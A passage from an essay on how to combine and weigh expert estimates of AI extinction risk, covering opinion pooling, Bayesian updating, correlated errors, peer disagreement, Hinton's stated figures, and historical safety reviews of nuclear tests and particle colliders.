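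Lehrer argued that anyone who refuses to take part is in effect giving everyone else a weight of zero, which is dogmatic. Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan (2012), in *Resolving Disagreement Through Mutual Respect*, accept that there is something odd about trusting a colleague's judgement and ignoring it when she disagrees. But they point out that a person can take her opinion into account once and then stop. In the second round of the example, the worried researcher drops from 30.4% to 22.6% because she counts the sceptic's opinion again, although he has told her nothing new about AI.

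Lehrer and Wagner offered another interpretation of the rounds, in which each round uses a different set of weights. One set would express how well people understand the question, another how well they recognise experts, another how well they recognise people who recognise experts, and so on. Martini and colleagues object that nobody can make these judgements beyond the first few levels, yet the higher levels affect the result.

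In this model, a person can also pull the consensus towards his own estimate by trusting himself more, without any new evidence. If the sceptic had given his own estimate a weight of 0.95 and his colleague's 0.05, the consensus would have been 6.4% instead of 17.3%.

The combined probability therefore depends heavily on where the weights come from. *Allocating the weights in the linear opinion pool* (Genest and McConway, 1990) reviews several proposals for what the weights might mean. The obvious choice is to weight experts by their past accuracy, but nobody has a record of correct forecasts about human extinction, so researchers would have to rely on reputation. Martini and colleagues, citing earlier work by Roger Cooke, report that people's apparent expertise usually has no positive correlation with their performance.

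Even sensible weights would not make the consensus accurate. The calculation uses only the opinions and the weights, so it would give 17% whether the worried researcher based her estimate on years of testing AI systems or on a frightening film, unless her colleague knew this and weighted her accordingly. Martini and colleagues think the model works better for disagreements about preferences, such as where friends should have dinner, because the aim there is a result the group can accept. On that view, the model could help a committee decide how much extinction risk to tolerate, but could not help it estimate the risk.

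### Why averaging is not Bayesian updating

A decision maker can also start with their own prior probability, treat the experts' opinions as evidence, and apply the rule for updating odds. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* describes this approach, which is called supra-Bayesian. The result can differ greatly from an average of the experts' probabilities, even when the experts agree.

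Suppose everyone starts with a 1% credence in extinction, or odds of 1 to 99. Two experts then study different evidence, and each arrives at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, which is the same as 11 to 99. Each expert must have found evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11. If the two bodies of evidence are independent, a person who had both would multiply the ratios:

1/99 × 11 × 11 = 121/99, a probability of 55%

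If both experts read the same report, the likelihood ratio of 11 counts only once, and the right answer is 10%. Averaging gives 10% in both cases, which is correct when the experts share all their evidence but less than a fifth of the correct figure when they share none.

Independence here means that the two bodies of evidence are unrelated both if extinction is coming and if it isn't. Real experts usually share some of their evidence but not all of it. If the two had read the same report, with a likelihood ratio of 5, and each had also done a private experiment with a ratio of 2.2, each would still reach 10%, since 5 × 2.2 = 11. Counting the shared report once, their combined evidence would have a ratio of 5 × 2.2 × 2.2, or 24.2, which raises the 1% prior to about 20%.

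The effect grows quickly with more experts. Five experts who each moved from 1% to 10% on independent evidence would together support a probability above 99.9%. Treating the evidence of the thousands of researchers in the AI Impacts surveys as independent would lead to absurdly confident conclusions, so anyone using the surveys sensibly must assume that most of the evidence overlaps. AI researchers read many of the same papers and see many of the same models.

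Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, use the word synergy for cases in which combined evidence supports a higher probability than any of the experts gave. They regard it as a fault of averaging that it can never produce this. Their own rule, which they call Upco, multiplies probabilities. For two people with credences p and q, the result is

pq ÷ (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

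For credences of 40% and 80%, for example, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, calculate about 73%, whereas the average is 60%.

If two experts both say 10%, the same formula gives 1.2%. This simple form suits people who started at 50%, because their estimates of 10% reflect evidence against extinction, and two such estimates reflect twice as much. If they started at 1%, an estimate of 10% reflects evidence for extinction. Dietrich and List therefore correct the formula for people's starting probability, and when that is 1%, the corrected formula gives the 55% calculated above.

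The starting point matters just as much when experts disagree. Suppose the worried researcher at 50% and the sceptic at 1% have independent evidence. If both started at 1%, the sceptic's evidence did not change his estimate, and the combined evidence supports 50%. If both started at 50%, the worried researcher's evidence changed nothing, and the combined answer is 1%. The final probabilities are the same in both cases. Surveys collect only those, not the starting probabilities, so readers cannot tell how to combine the researchers' answers.

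Averaging agrees with Bayes' rule in special circumstances. *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating* (Genest and Schervish, 1985) showed that a linear pool can be the correct response for a decision maker who has specified only what the experts' answers will be on average and wants the formula to meet a consistency condition. But according to *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2023), when the experts share a common prior, linear pooling cannot match the Bayesian answer except in trivial cases, while geometric pooling sometimes can.

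### How many independent opinions a survey contains

Averaging is most useful when people's errors differ, because estimates that are too high partly cancel those that are too low. Scientists average repeated measurements of a physical quantity for the same reason. Averaging does not remove an error that everyone shares, however many people take part.

A standard formula measures the damage. If n people's errors are equally large on average, and any two people's errors have a correlation of r, the average of their estimates is as reliable as the average of

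n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. This is the effective sample size. For 1,500 respondents, about as many as in AI Impacts' latest wave, it depends on the correlation as follows.

| Correlation between errors | Effective number of independent respondents |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 |
| 0.01 | 94 |
| 0.05 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 |

If the correlation between researchers' errors is 0.2, even a million estimates are worth no more than 5 independent ones, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.2. The estimates could still vary widely, since 80% of the variation in the errors is individual, but their centre might be far from the truth.

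Nobody knows how correlated respondents' errors about extinction are, since measuring this would require knowing the true risk. The correlation is probably above zero, because respondents in one field hear the same arguments and may all know little about, say, microbiology. They also answer the same question, and framing effects in AI Impacts' surveys show that a few words can shift a whole group's answers in one direction. A large survey can therefore measure its respondents' opinions precisely without giving an equally precise estimate of the risk.

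The same limit applies to a well-known argument for trusting majorities, the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785. Suppose people vote on a yes-or-no question, each is more likely than not to be right, and they make their mistakes independently. Then a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 65% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less reliable, and in a group of 101 it is right about 2% of the time.

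The December 2024 survey result gives little help to anyone who wants to rely on Condorcet's theorem. If the answers are treated as votes on whether the evidence supports a risk of at least 10%, 51% of the 1,489 researchers who answered voted yes. If each researcher had an independent 60% chance of being right, about 60% should have voted the same way, and a split as close as 51 to 49 would practically never happen. If each had only a 51% chance, the split would be unsurprising, but the majority would be right only about 78% of the time, even with complete independence.

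### Extremising

Some forecasters move a pooled probability further from 50%, which is called extremising, to correct for averages being too moderate. Dietrich and List explain that if several experts each start from a much lower prior and reach 90% on separate evidence, the group has more evidence than any one of them, so its probability should be above 90%. A common method is to pool the probabilities and then raise the resulting odds to a power greater than 1.

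For the four estimates of extinction, the geometric mean of odds was 3.2%. Extremising this by squaring the odds lowers it to 0.1%. The arithmetic mean was 15.3%, and squaring its odds lowers it to about 3.1%. Both reductions assume that 50% is the neutral starting point, so they don't by themselves support the sceptics. If the researchers all started from a prior of 1%, then 3.2% is an increase, and extremising should raise it further. Dividing the pooled odds by the prior odds, squaring the result and multiplying by the prior odds gives 9.5%.

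A forecaster who extremises has to choose a starting point and a power, and in this example the choice of starting point alone determines whether the answer is 0.1% or 9.5%. For ordinary subjects, such as elections, forecasters can set the power by checking which value would have worked best on past questions, but they can't do this for extinction because there are no past questions to check.

### Roger Cooke's scored experts

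Cooke, a mathematician who studies expert judgement, developed a method that judges experts by test results instead of reputation. An analyst asks experts about the unknown quantity and also asks them questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives three values that they think the true figure has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If the expert is well calibrated, about 18 of 20 true answers should fall between the lowest and highest values.

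The analyst scores the experts on calibration and on how narrow their ranges are, since anyone can be right by giving very wide ranges. Each expert's weight in a linear pool is the product of the two scores, and experts with poor calibration may get no weight. Lehrer and Wagner left open how to set the weights, and this method sets them by performance.

The method depends on test questions that resemble the real one. Human extinction has never happened, so a forecaster who always said 0% would have a perfect score and one who said 1% a year would do slightly worse, regardless of which of them understood the danger better. Analysts also can't draw 20 test cases from other civilisations that built superintelligence, because there are no known cases.

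The nearest substitutes are questions about AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the median forecasts for 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey with what had happened by the time ChatGPT became popular. It judged the forecasts "just right" overall, though whether AI had reached a milestone was often subjective. Experts in the later Persuasion Tournament underestimated AI's progress on all four tests with known results. The researchers' scores could therefore vary considerably depending on which questions an analyst chose.

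Weighting people by their accuracy scores might still have little effect on the pooled risk. In the Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk, so this weighting would probably have barely changed the pooled figure.

### What defenders of pooling reply

Defenders can point to a long record of success. Clemen's review of research from several fields, *Combining forecasts* (1989), concluded that combining forecasts can make them substantially more accurate, and that simple methods often work reasonably well compared with complex ones. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* adds that linear pooling often beats more sophisticated methods because those methods tend to overfit, or fit accidents in past data. In the Persuasion Tournament, too, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than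 those of individual forecasters.

This evidence justifies pooling on the kinds of questions researchers have tested, such as economic forecasts. Pooling would not have helped on those questions unless the errors were partly independent. Assuming the same about extinction is an extrapolation, because everyone relies on the same few arguments about an event that has never happened.

Defenders of the arithmetic mean also have a mathematical argument that doesn't assume independence. Under the Brier score used in forecasting tournaments, where lower is better, the mean of several forecasts never scores worse than the individual forecasts do on average. If extinction does not happen, the pooled forecast of 15.3% scores 0.023, while the four researchers average 0.065. If extinction does happen, the pooled forecast scores 0.718 and the researchers average 0.760. A reader who has no idea which of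 the four to believe can therefore expect a better score from using the mean than from picking one at random.

That advantage is real but modest. If extinction does not happen, three of the four researchers will have scored better than the mean, which is high only because the fourth said 50%. And when everyone in a group is badly mistaken, the mean can be more accurate than most of their estimates and still be far from correct.

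Another reply is that a pooled figure only summarises the answers and need not be an estimate of the risk. This is a good defence as long as people who quote the figure use it that way. Adamczewski chose the median to summarise the AI Impacts data, but he had very low confidence that it improved on the mean. He had very high confidence that publishing the range of answers alongside the pooled figure would be an improvement. For the four researchers, that would mean printing "from 0.1% to 50%" next to whichever of 3.2%, 5.5% and 15.3% the analyst preferred.

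## How a researcher should weigh colleagues' opinions

Researchers who know what their colleagues think can privately combine those opinions before giving an estimate, much as an analyst pools survey answers. Geoffrey Hinton seems to have done this to reach his range of 10% to 20%, one of the most quoted figures for the risk from AI.

### Hinton's two estimates

In a recorded Q&A with METR, published in June 2024, Hinton said that he puts the existential threat above 50%. He explained that he doesn't say so because other people think it is lower, and that 10% to 20% is a plausible figure that takes account of the views of everybody he knows. The higher number is his independent impression, or what he would believe from the evidence and arguments alone. The lower one includes deference, which means moving towards other people's estimates because they hold them.

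Most readers see only one of Hinton's two estimates. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes his "more than 50 percent" and leaves out the adjustment. Newspapers usually print only the adjusted estimate. Currier (2024), in *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity*, quotes a December 2024 Guardian report that gives 10% to 20% as Hinton's estimate for extinction within three decades. The Guardian wrote that he had "shortened the odds", although he had given METR the same range six months earlier.

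It isn't clear whether Hinton changed his estimate or only the figure he quotes. If he "actually" thinks the risk is above 50% and quotes a lower figure out of respect for colleagues, he has not deferred to them, because his own estimate is the same. But his figure of 10% to 20% takes everyone's opinion into account, so it sounds like a considered belief that he would now bet on.

If Hinton did defer, the size of the change is defensible. He hasn't described a calculation, but suppose he averaged his own 50% with a typical colleague's 5%, the median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. To reach 15%, he would have to give his own estimate a weight of 2/9 and his colleagues' 7/9 (50% × 2/9 + 5% × 7/9 = 15%). Those weights make sense for someone who thinks the whole field contains only four or five independent opinions, including his own, which is not an absurd view given how much of their evidence AI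 researchers share.

Other remarks suggest he did nothing so careful. In a June 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he called both LeCun's and Yudkowsky's positions extreme and described his own 10% to 20% as "just gut". News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* reports that he places himself among the reasonable people, between deniers who say 0% and doomsayers who say 99%. Being in the middle is a poor reason for choosing a number, because the middle depends on who holds the extreme views, and halfway between 0% and 99% is about 50%. Either of his figures would also convey that the risk is serious, which was the purpose he gave the Guardian.

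A listener who hears only "10% to 20%" can't tell whether Hinton finds the arguments fairly weak or finds them strong but has deferred to people who don't. The figure could also rise because his colleagues became more worried, even if he had learned nothing new about AI. His own estimate of above 50% is more informative about what he makes of the evidence.

### Splitting the difference

Philosophers have studied this problem mostly by considering pairs of people who disagree. An epistemic peer is someone you think is as likely as you to be right about a question, usually because you both have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it. AI researchers who seem to be peers can disagree widely. Hanania describes a 2022 chart on which experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 run from 0.1% to 100%, spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. A sceptic at 0.1% and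 a worried colleague at 50% could both be well informed.

David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) describes two friends who divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One concludes that they each owe $43, and the other says $45. They have done this many times and are equally reliable, so when they learn that they disagree, each should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely. The first friend can't argue that the second must have made a mistake because the answer is $43, since that sum is what they disagree about. Any reason for trusting oneself more has to be independent of the disputed reasoning.

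Adam Elga gives the general rule in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). When you discover that a colleague disagrees with you, your probability that you are right should equal the probability you would have given beforehand to being right in such a disagreement. If the colleague is a peer, that probability is one half, which is why this is called the "equal weight view".

If the two researchers average their estimates of 50% and 0.1%, both arrive at about 25%. The worried researcher's odds fall from 1:1 to about 1:3, so she treats the sceptic's opinion as evidence with a likelihood ratio of one third. The sceptic's odds rise from 1:999 to about 1:3, so he treats hers as evidence with a ratio of about 330. He could reasonably question whether she is 330 times as likely to say 50% if extinction is coming as she is if it isn't. Taking the geometric mean of their odds would move both researchers'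 odds by the same factor, in opposite directions, and give about 3%. Elga's rule doesn't determine which average to use, because it concerns the chance that a person is right, and a probability of 0.1% or 50% isn't right or wrong in the way that an answer of $43 is.

The sceptic might also appeal to an exception Christensen allows, for answers that common sense rules out. If one friend had announced a share of $450, more than the whole bill, the other could dismiss it without redoing the sum, because both accept the total on the bill. The sceptic and the worried researcher have no comparable fact that they both accept. The sceptic may find 50% absurd and the worried researcher may feel the same about 0.1%, but these reactions come from their views about AI.

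### Kelly's total evidence view

Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view ignores the evidence the two people started with. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), he argues that a reasonable belief depends on all of a person's evidence, including the first-order evidence and the fact that a peer reads it differently. Otherwise, two people who both misjudged their evidence could become perfectly reasonable just by averaging their opinions.

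The two researchers therefore need not change their estimates by the same amount. If the arguments and experiments they share support an estimate of about 1%, the worried researcher should lower their estimate a lot and the sceptic should raise theirs only a little. If the evidence supports 40%, the sceptic should make most of the adjustment.

The obvious objection is that neither researcher knows which of them has misread the evidence. Both think they have read it correctly, so both will conclude that the other should change their view. Kelly's view is better understood as an account of who is being reasonable than as a method for finding out, and it is hard to see how any method could guarantee that people notice when they have misread the evidence. In practice, following Kelly's view leads the two researchers to re-examine the evidence, which averaging their opinions does not.

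Kelly also accepts that the opinions of many peers who reached the same conclusion independently can outweigh a lone dissenter's own reading of the evidence. So on both views, how much weight Hinton should give the opinions of the people he knows depends on how independent those opinions are.

### Whether they are still peers

These theories tell the sceptic to give weight to a peer, but he may deny that his colleague is one. Elga discusses two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and about many connected moral and factual questions. Ann thinks Beth has been wrong about nearly all of those other questions, so she had no reason to expect Beth to be right about abortion, and the equal weight view doesn't tell her to move halfway towards Beth's position.

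Hinton and LeCun look like a similar pair. In a New Statesman interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What does Geoffrey Hinton believe about AGI existential risk?* (2023), the journalist asked Hinton for the strongest argument against his position. Hinton cited LeCun, who he said thinks it is rubbish, and then traced their disagreement to whether ChatGPT understands what it is saying. Hinton believes it does. LeCun believes that understanding the world requires acting on it physically. Hinton objected that astrophysicists can't act on black holes.

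If Hinton thinks LeCun is wrong about what current systems understand, he has some reason to expect LeCun to be wrong about what future systems will do. But LeCun can reason the same way about Hinton, and the more questions they disagree about, the less either would have to listen to the other. Anyone with a consistent set of unusual opinions could use this reasoning to ignore everyone who doesn't share them.

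Under Christensen's independence requirement, Hinton cannot do this, because he must set aside the connected disputes as well. That leaves him little to compare except outward signs, such as the credentials and track records that Goldman recommends to laypeople. He and LeCun are close on those, since they shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio. This doesn't show that they are equally good judges of extinction risk, but it makes it hard for either to treat the other's view as worthless.

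The disagreement may also be narrower than it seems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, both sides expected AI to outperform people at most cognitive work by 2100. They could treat each other as peers on that question and then look for the specific claims they disagree about.

### Aumann's theorem

Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) proves that such a disagreement cannot exist under two conditions. The first is that the two people have a common prior, meaning that they would give the same probability to everything if they had the same information. The second is that their present credences are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. The two credences must then be equal, even if the people have seen different evidence and never disclose it.

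The proof starts from the fact that each person's information divides the possible states of the world into groups, where the person can't tell apart the states within a group. If the credences are common knowledge, both people know that the true state is in some set M made up entirely of groups in which the first person's credence in extinction is q₁. The probability of extinction given M is an average of the credences in those groups, so it is q₁. M is also made up entirely of groups in which the second person's credence is q₂, so by the same reasoning this probability is q₂. Therefore q₁ = q₂.

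John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 how people might get there. If two such people take turns announcing their credences and revise each time, they agree after a finite number of steps. They need not agree on the average, however. Suppose our two researchers both started at 1% and then saw independent evidence. To reach 50%, the worried researcher must have found evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99, and to reach 0.1% the sceptic must have found evidence with a ratio of about 0.1. Once they hear each other's figures, both can work this out:

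1/99 × 99 × 0.1 ≈ 0.1, a probability of about 9%

Had they both started at 10%, the same two announcements would bring them to about 0.9%.

Researchers have announced their estimates for years without changing them, so at least one of Aumann's assumptions must fail. The common prior is the most likely to fail. Someone who starts from the record of past technologies will have a much lower prior probability of extinction than someone who starts from the fate of less intelligent species. Researchers also doubt that their opponents weigh evidence as Aumann's ideal reasoners would, and they may be right.

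The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006) that different priors do not fully excuse a disagreement, because people can ask where their priors came from. If the sceptic believes that temperament and upbringing gave him a low prior, and could as easily have given him his colleague's, he has no reason to favour his own. To keep disagreeing, he has to think that whatever formed his prior was more likely to make it accurate than whatever formed hers. Some sceptics think this, for example because they believe that years spent among people who worry about AI distort a person's judgement.

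### Counting the same opinion twice

Deference makes published estimates less useful to everyone else. Suppose three researchers' independent impressions of the risk are 40%, 4% and 4%. The first publishes 40%. The second averages this with her own 4% and publishes 22%. The third averages 40%, 22% and his own 4%, and also publishes 22%. A reader who averages the three published figures gets 28%, but the average of the independent impressions is 16%.

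The reader has unknowingly given the first researcher's impression a weight of two thirds, because the other two figures also include it. The order of publication alone can change the result a great deal.

| Who publishes the 40% impression | Published figures | Reader's average |
|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 40%, 22%, 22% | 28% |
| Second researcher | 4%, 22%, 10% | 12% |
| Third researcher | 4%, 4%, 16% | 8% |

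Each researcher in this example acted reasonably, taking account of the available opinions and publishing an honest belief. The published figures are also closer together than the impressions behind them, so a reader is likely to see more agreement than there is and to trust the average more.

Researchers should report both their independent impression and what they believe after hearing their colleagues' views, as Hinton did in his session with METR. A reader can then average the independent impressions, counting each once, and compare the result with the average of the later beliefs. AI Impacts' surveys ask only for a probability, so one respondent may give an independent impression while another gives an estimate that has moved towards the previous survey's median. In that case, the new survey partly counts the old result again.

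Fully independent impressions are rare, because researchers learn most of their arguments from other people. But a researcher who has checked a colleague's argument and found it convincing can include it in her own impression. She should leave out any adjustment she makes only because the colleague believes it.

### Why a field needs people who don't defer

An adjusted estimate can also hide the reasons behind it. Perhaps the first researcher estimated 40% because of an experiment, and the second estimated 4% because she noticed a flaw in it. When she publishes 22%, she appears to half agree with him, and nobody learns about the flaw.

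If everyone defers, they may also all work on the same ideas. Philip Kitcher made this point in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), using models in which scientists choose between rival methods. Suppose ten researchers are looking for a way to align superintelligence, and they would have a 60% chance of success if they all worked on the favoured method. If three moved to a less promising method, the remaining seven might still have a 59% chance, and the three might have 17%. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.41 × 0.83, or 66%. The group does better when some members work on a method they all consider less promising. Kitcher thought ambition could lead scientists to do this, since a scientist may prefer a small chance of sole credit to a share in the favoured project.

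In the computer models of Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), scientists repeatedly try whichever of two methods currently looks better and learn the results of the colleagues they are connected to. When all the scientists see each other's results, the group settles on a method faster but more often picks the worse one. A run of bad luck early on can persuade everyone to abandon the better method, and then nobody collects the results that would correct the mistake. Zollman gives the example of stomach ulcers. Most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers after a large study in 1954 failed to find bacteria in the stomach, and Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it only in the 1980s.

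Stubbornness can protect a group in the same way as poor communication, but in Zollman's models a group with too much of both may never settle on a method. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor also found in 2017 that restricting communication helps mainly when the problem is hard, such as when the two methods are nearly equally good or the data are scarce. Research on extinction risk is plausibly hard in this way, though scientists in these models get results from their experiments, and nobody gets such feedback about extinction.

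### What to investigate and what to believe

The arguments for diversity concern what researchers do, while the case for deference concerns what they should believe. When two informed people put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and 50%, at least one of them has probably made a serious mistake. A researcher who is certain the mistake is the other person's, with no independent reason to think so, is overconfident. So is one who doesn't change their estimate at all when a whole field of informed people disagrees with them.

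A researcher still need not defer to every critic. Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) reports that Huang insisted there is virtually no chance of AI causing human extinction by 2030, and that Hinton suggested in reply that Nvidia has a commercial interest in rapid AI development. Such an interest is an independent reason to give an opinion less weight. Hinton would have to give less weight, for the same reason, to people who share his fears and earn their living from them.

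The second researcher in the earlier example can therefore believe 16%, the average of the three impressions, and still spend her time on the flaw that made her say 4%. If she is right about the flaw, the first researcher loses his grounds for 40%, and everyone's estimate should fall. A worried researcher can likewise keep looking for dangerous behaviour in AI systems after colleagues have persuaded her to lower her credence from 50% to 15%. Keeping what one believes separate from what one works on is not always easy, since people tend to work harder on ideas they believe in, and some fields probably owe discoveries to overconfident researchers.

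Unlike a researcher, an official who has to decide whether to restrict AI gains nothing from being original. If she adopts one scientist's impression because it is vivid or convenient, other people bear the consequences. She needs a probability estimate that takes account of informed people on both sides, which is roughly what Hinton's lower figure is meant to be. She also needs each adviser's own impression and the reasons for it, because otherwise she can't tell whether they formed their opinions independently or are repeating the same one.

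If Anyone Builds It's *But experts don't all agree about the risks!* treats the lack of consensus as a sign of an immature technical field and mostly recommends looking at the arguments on each side. That is good advice for anyone with the time to follow it. Experts in an immature field have had fewer chances to find out that they were wrong, so their opinions deserve less deference than those of structural engineers. But a newcomer's own reading of the arguments hasn't been tested that way either, so it would be odd to trust it more than the experts' opinions.

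## How scientists have settled comparable questions

Structural engineers have earned trust in their judgment partly by loading beams until they break and comparing the results with their predictions. Nobody can test predictions of human extinction that way. But at least twice, scientists have had to decide whether an experiment might destroy the world, and they relied on calculations rather than a poll.

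### Averaging measurements

Scientists often combine numbers from different people, but the numbers are usually measurements. Suppose one laboratory measures a quantity as 10 ± 1 and another as 14 ± 2, where the figure after the ± is the standard error, the typical size of the measurement's error. A meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies, normally weights each result by its precision, or 1 divided by the square of its standard error. The weights here are 1 and ¼:

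(1 × 10 + ¼ × 14) ÷ (1 + ¼) = 10.8

The combined result has a standard error of 1 ÷ √(1 + ¼), or 0.9, which is smaller than either laboratory's. A plain average would give 12 ± 1.1, which is less precise than the first laboratory's result alone.

Scientists base the weights on known error, such as how much an instrument's readings vary, not on the laboratories' reputations. Standard errors also help show whether two results are compatible. The gap of 4 here could plausibly arise by chance. If the second laboratory had reported 30 ± 2, at least one experiment would almost certainly have a fault, and the scientists should look for it before averaging the results.

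Meta-analysis still involves some judgement. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller notes that different methods of meta-analysis can give different results for the same evidence.

Estimates of extinction risk have no known standard errors, so rules for pooling opinions have to base their weights on something else. An analyst could ask researchers how uncertain they are, but this would reward confidence. Someone who answered 1% ± 0.1 would get 2,500 times the weight of someone who answered 10% ± 5, and the combined estimate would be almost exactly 1%. When informed people answer 0.1% and 50%, their disagreement is more like that of the laboratories that reported 10 and 30, and finding the error matters more than choosing how to average the answers.

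### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility of a burning atmosphere as early as 1942, according to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023). He suggested that the heat of a fission bomb might make hydrogen in air and water fuse into helium. The fusion would release more heat and might consume the whole atmosphere. Physicists also had to consider nitrogen, which makes up most of the air.

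Emil Konopinski worked on the problem with Teller at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. In 1946 they and a colleague, Cloyd Marvin, set out the calculation in a report. The first nuclear test had taken place in July 1945, so the people who approved it must have relied on earlier versions of this work.

The calculation compares how fast hot air gains and loses energy. It gains energy when nitrogen nuclei collide and react, and it loses energy when its electrons give off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent. The reaction can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it. Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. In their worst case, every collision in which two nuclei touched caused a reaction, and all the energy stayed where the reaction released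 it.

Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, but the ratio of losses to gains fell as the air got hotter, reaching about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's conclusion that reaching such a temperature would take bombs that "greatly exceed the bombs now under consideration". A bomb would have to heat more than 1,000 cubic metres of air, and in a volume that large the electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light.

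Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, said in a 1991 interview that Konopinski had shown igniting the atmosphere to be "incredibly impossible" (as quoted in a Physics Forums post). Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were more cautious in 1946. They called it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but thought further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They also warned that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still contaminate the atmosphere catastrophically.

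A later mistake at the same laboratory supports their caution. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which a thermonuclear device released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The designers' calculations had left out one form of lithium, which turned out to supply most of the energy. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

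Castle Bravo's designers were wrong by a factor of about two to four. An error that large in the atmospheric calculation would have exceeded its safety margin of 1.6, but it would not necessarily have meant disaster. The margin was calculated for a temperature no planned bomb could reach, and it already included exaggerated assumptions. Konopinski and his colleagues assumed the worst wherever they lacked data, which left room for mistakes they had not noticed.

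### Cosmic rays and colliders

The next scare began in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Johnson (2009) recounts in *The Black Hole Case* that the physicist Frank Wilczek, replying to a published letter about the danger of black holes, dismissed that danger but added that the machine might conceivably make strangelets, lumps of a hypothetical form of matter. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but questions about the collider's safety spread through the press.

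Wilczek and three other physicists then reviewed the risks for Brookhaven. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered three ways in which a collision might destroy the Earth:

- A black hole might form and swallow the planet.
- Empty space might turn out to be unstable, and a collision might tip it into a lower-energy state. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.
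- A strangelet might convert the ordinary matter around it into more strange matter.

The strangelet disaster could happen only if strange matter were stable in bulk, tiny lumps of it lasted long enough to do harm, the collider could make them, and they carried a negative charge. Jaffe and colleagues gave theoretical reasons for thinking each of these conditions unlikely.

They could also point to a natural experiment. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. Jaffe and colleagues cite an estimate by Piet Hut and Martin Rees that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. None has destroyed empty space. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in its lifetime, so the chance that it would do so is at most about

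2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

The Moon gives similar evidence about strangelets. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have struck iron in its surface about 10²⁸ times without turning it into strange matter. But this evidence is weaker, because strangelets made by a cosmic ray might move too fast to settle in the Moon, whereas those made in a collider might be almost at rest. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged that the Moon's survival puts no limit on the risk if only gold collisions at RHIC's energies make strangelets, and only slow ones.

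Dar, De Rujula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, tried to close this gap by considering collisions in open space. Stars form from the matter there, so dangerous strangelets would eventually end up inside stars and make them explode. From the observed number of exploding stars, they calculated that the risk was less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of running the collider. They considered RHIC safe "beyond reasonable doubt", but conceded that someone can always invent a special hypothesis to escape such an argument.

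Critics then found problems in the reviews. Adrian Kent pointed out mistakes in the stated probabilities in 2004, and a year later Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom identified a deeper flaw. As Ord and colleagues describe it, the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Even if most planets had been destroyed, observers on the rest would see much the same history as we do. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, partly by using estimates of when planets formed, and put the risk below 10⁻¹² per year. By then RHIC had been running for five years on the basis of the uncorrected argument.

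According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string theory also undermined the assumptions Wilczek had used to rule out black holes. In some theories with extra dimensions, tiny black holes might form at the energies of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine that CERN was building near Geneva.

CERN therefore commissioned another review. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, estimated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have hit the Earth since it formed. The LHC was expected to produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of its two main detectors, so cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth. Across the visible universe, they have produced the equivalent of about 10³¹ programmes.

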